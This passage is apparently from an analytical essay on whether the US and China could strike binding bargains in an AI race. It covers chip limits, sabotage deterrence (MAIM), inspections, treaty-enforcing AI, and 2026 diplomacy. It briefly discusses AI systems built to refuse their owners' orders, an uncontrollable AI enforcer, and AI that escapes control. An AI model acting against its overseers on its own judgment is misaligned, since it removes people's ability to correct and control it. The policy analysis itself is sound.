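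Computing power looks like a suitable subject for such a bargain, because governments can count chips, hand them over or destroy them. Suppose that each country's chance of winning equals its share of the world's effective computing power. A could then hold up to three times as much as B without provoking a war. Chadefaux concedes that a state cannot hand over knowledge or experience, but argues that it can compensate by giving up more of the material things that make knowledge useful. If A found methods that tripled what it got out of each chip, it would have to cut its stock of chips to match B's. If the gain were thirtyfold, it could keep only a tenth as many chips as B. But B would have to know how good the methods were, and A would want to hide them, since it would have to give up chips for every improvement it admitted.

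Chips also produce income, which makes them harder to give up than battleships. Chadefaux doubts that China would reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. When the same resource brings both benefits and power, war becomes possible again in his model if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. He suggests that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy might be the most dangerous pair, though he admits that it is hard to observe how much governments value the future. The United States and China might fit this description if the American lead grew, but the idea is too speculative to support a forecast.

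Other countries complicate the bargain. If China gave up chips to satisfy the United States, it would also weaken itself against everyone else, and Chadefaux shows that a state may prefer war to a concession for this reason. Giving up power can also look like treason at home. After Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a second naval agreement in 1930, many right-wing politicians and army officers saw him as a traitor, and someone tried to assassinate him that year.

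A state's power may jump when it crosses a threshold, as it does when it acquires its first nuclear weapon. A rising state then has to concede either too little to reassure its rival or so much that it becomes the one in danger. Limits on computing power would work best if both countries agreed to stay well below any such threshold.

### Growing in step

Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on a similar idea when they limited their nuclear arsenals in the SALT and START treaties and verified compliance with satellites and inspections. Balanced growth can last only if each country can see the other's capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

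Patience cannot make up for the lack of a decisive-violation safeguard, because the gains from a successful breakout also last forever. Suppose each country gets half of the prize every year while the balance holds, and one considers a secret breakout. If it succeeds, it gets everything from then on. If it fails, both go back to racing, which was worth a quarter of the prize to each in the earlier example. A very patient government gains from the breakout if its chance of success is above one in three. Even if retaliation left a failed cheat with nothing, the threshold would rise only to one in two.

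Forethought worries that a country could build the technology for a breakout in secret. The speed of progress matters too. If one country secretly let its systems double in capability every month while the agreement held the other's constant, its systems would be eight times as capable after three months. Retaliation after an annual inspection would come far too late.

Forethought also suggests agreements that expire, perhaps after twenty years. The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because they did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. An expiry date makes an agreement easier to sign, but the country that is stronger when it expires would get better terms in the next negotiation, so both would have a reason to race as the deadline approached.

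Even a state that could deter its rival indefinitely might prefer war, as Powell describes, because deterrence costs money every year and a victory would end the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought American leaders would then have to consider starting the war at the best moment for them. If an even split gives a state 0.5 of the total benefits each year and war is worth 0.4, the state would prefer war once deterrence cost it more than a tenth of the total benefits each year. An AI race is less likely to reach that point than the missile race was, because data centres also earn money.

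### Deterrence by sabotage

Two countries might keep the balance by leaving their AI systems vulnerable to each other's attacks. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed a comparable idea for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw its rival seeking dominance would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. If both states expected this, neither would try to dominate.

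This arrangement does not require anyone to believe a promise, because the laggard keeps the means to stop the leader. But it works only if the laggard notices the attempt in time. A government can see a missile launch, but an intelligence explosion might begin with a software change that leaves a data centre looking the same from above. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also doubted that cyberattacks would be enough, and strikes on data centres would risk war with a nuclear power. Sabotage also destroys machines more easily than knowledge. If the engineers and a copy of the model survive, the laggard gains only the time its rival needs to replace the chips.

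Powell's work on first strikes suggests that the advantage of attacking first could also lead to war. Let f be the amount by which attacking first raises a state's chance of winning and being attacked first lowers it, and let d be the share of the benefits that the contest would destroy. War is certain between patient states if 2f(1 − d) > d. If d is a fifth, this requires a state's chance of winning to be more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked first. If d is a twentieth, a gap of just over five points is enough. A threat of sabotage is more believable if sabotage would destroy little, but states are then also more tempted to use it early.

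Mutual vulnerability would be hard to maintain as well. A country might move its data centres underground to protect them from terrorists or storms, and its rival could take this as preparation for a breakout. The two governments would need to agree on which defences to give up, as they did with missile defences, and allow inspections to check compliance.

### What inspectors could check

All these arrangements depend on each government knowing what the other has. Satellites can find large data centres and help analysts estimate their capacity. It is much harder to tell from outside which algorithms the chips are running, especially if companies keep their best models for internal use. Chips could record the training they do, and inspectors could check those records by repeating small samples of the work. Each country would still worry that inspectors might steal its methods. Forethought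 hopes advanced AI will make it possible to confirm compliance without revealing anything compromising.

The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951, shows how monitoring can help without a strong enforcer. It placed the members' coal and steel industries under a High Authority, which could fine a member but could not force it to obey. Chadefaux thinks the monitoring was still useful, because a member that kept breaking the rules would have revealed its hostile intentions early. But it takes years to turn steel into an army. If AI let a country turn spare chips into a decisive advantage within weeks, a warning would leave its rival little time to respond.

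Chips may also be getting harder to track. Brundage's proposal for audits relies on the few companies that make most advanced chips. In November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, Reuters reported. He thought China was probably many years behind. But as Chinese factories improve, foreign companies' sales records will cover fewer of China's chips, and inspectors will depend more on access that Beijing can refuse.

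Better information can also make war more likely. Powell argues that this happened in the 1930s. Britain was at first unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly confident that it could not satisfy him, and it went to war. If inspectors reported that a rival was a month from a decisive advantage, the government that sent them might attack. Inspections are therefore safer if combined with limits that keep either side from getting that close.

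### AI systems that hold their owners to a deal

Chip limits, balanced growth and sabotage could prevent any country from winning, but they could do little to control a country that had won, because it could ignore the limits and stop the sabotage. A promise could bind the winner only if something inside its own armed forces and AI systems resisted its orders.

Forethought suggests that AI could make such a promise binding. Each country could authorize AI systems to retaliate against violations even if its leaders no longer wanted to. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system for launching nuclear weapons after an attack had killed the leadership, was a crude version of this. An AI system could be more proportionate, answering a small violation with a small response. A country could also bind itself by installing a system that would damage its own economy or weapons if it broke the agreement.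 Less destructively, it could train its most capable AI to refuse to help subjugate other countries.

Suppose the winner has promised to split a prize worth 100 evenly, and has built a system meant to destroy 80% of the prize if it takes the whole prize instead. Breaking the promise is worth 20 to the winner if the system works and 100 if it fails, while keeping the promise is worth 50. The winner therefore keeps its promise if it thinks the system has at least a 62.5% chance of working. But the winner built the system and would know of any hidden way to switch it off. Its rival would have to verify the system before the race ended, and Forethought admits that this brings back the problem of observing what the other side is doing.

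A system that cannot be switched off is also dangerous when it makes mistakes. If it had a 1% chance each year of punishing its owner for a violation that never happened, the chance of at least one such mistake over fifty years would be about 40%. The two countries could reduce the punishment to make mistakes less harmful, but in this example a punishment worth less than half the prize would no longer deter the winner.

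Automatic military retaliation would also conflict with the understanding Bessent announced in November that humans should be involved in military decisions. Letting leaders call off the retaliation would keep humans involved, but the threat would then not bind them. Economic penalties, or a model that refuses certain orders, would fit the understanding better.

### An enforcer that both sides build

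The two countries could build an enforcer together instead of binding themselves separately. Forethought imagines an impartial military force strong enough to deter either country from breaking the agreement and controlled by AI systems that follow its terms. In the past, a force that strong would have been the most valuable thing for either side to capture. Forethought argues that AI systems might be harder to capture, because both countries would design their motives and could make them resistant to tampering.

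States have built authorities above themselves before. The American states gave up most of their military power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies. European governments did this partly to make war between them less likely. But the American states still fought a civil war, and neither case involved two rival superpowers.

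An enforcer stronger than both countries would have to exist before either country won. The country in the lead would have to give up a good chance of winning in exchange for a guaranteed share, and it would have less reason to do so the further ahead it was. If the two countries built the enforcer together, each would have reason to suspect the other's engineers of hiding undetectable instructions in it. If the enforcer went wrong, no government would be strong enough to stop it. Even if it worked perfectly, the political leaders who designed it might use it to protect their own rule as well as the peace.

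### Whether the tools would arrive in time

The most optimistic argument for these devices is that they could end military rivalry between great powers. Rivals waste money on weapons and sometimes fight because nobody can enforce their agreements. AI could enforce them by following fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. Leaders would not need to trust it completely, since the agreement would only have to be better than war or defeat. They might by then already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and small agreements could make larger ones easier to reach.

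Forethought is more guarded. It is fairly unsure whether a deal of this size is possible, though more hopeful than not, and it worries that officials would find the best mechanisms too strange or untested. It also says a deal can be worth making even if it might fail. In its example of a US–China race, racing is certain to give each side 100 units, and an equal share is worth 5,000. Assuming logarithmic utility, a government that would get only 1 unit if its rival cheated would still prefer the deal if it thought the chance of cheating was below about 46%.

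Timing is a difficulty for both views, because the AI that could design and enforce a treaty might be almost as powerful as the AI that could make a treaty unnecessary for the winner. Suppose that a decisive advantage requires systems ten times as capable as those needed to enforce an agreement. If capability doubled every year, the two governments would have about three years and four months between the two stages. If it doubled every month, they would have just over three months. The first SALT talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years, and those governments were discussing weapons they already understood.

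Fear of losing might speed up negotiations. A government that saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage would press for a deal or threaten to attack while it still could. But this pressure could just as easily produce a war, particularly if each side had only weeks to decide whether to trust a new kind of AI system. Because one government might win before AI solved the commitment problem, they could gain time by starting with chip limits and inspections, which need less advanced technology, and testing the new AI systems while those limits held.

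### What governments and companies had promised by late 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in 2026 without agreeing to limit it. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their officials discussed AI in September while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Agreeing on the term does not define it, and inspectors would need a definition precise enough to measure.

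Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. This step requires little trust, because sharing a testing method does not oblige anyone to use it. The same is true of the alert channel for serious incidents that the two leaders had agreed on in September, because each country would usually want to hear about an AI system that had escaped control. However, a government may prefer to stay silent if the incident is embarrassing or reveals a secret capability.

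The understanding about human involvement in military decisions is more ambitious but hard to check. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines' recommendations. The machines would then in effect be choosing the targets, even if a human approved every attack.

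The summit brought no major breakthrough. The Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. The chip restrictions affect the balance of power, but they are not the kind of bargain Chadefaux describes, because the United States is limiting China's strength without limiting its own.

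American companies have made promises to their own government. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. No Chinese company signed it. An auditor who reports to an American company's board could make that company more careful, but would not reassure Beijing about how fast the company was advancing.

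Some industry leaders want to slow down further, but only as far as competition allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently ranked Chinese models behind American ones, yet American observers kept describing China as catching up. Qian thinks they do so more from anxiety about losing than because of any measurement.

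Pacing within a lead would not require the United States to rely on a Chinese promise. But in Powell's model, a larger expected lead is also a larger shift in power, so the margin that would let American companies slow down safely could give China more reason to race or to attack. An agreed limit would avoid this problem, but it would need inspections that neither government has publicly proposed. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle the tariff cuts left unfinished in Shenzhen.
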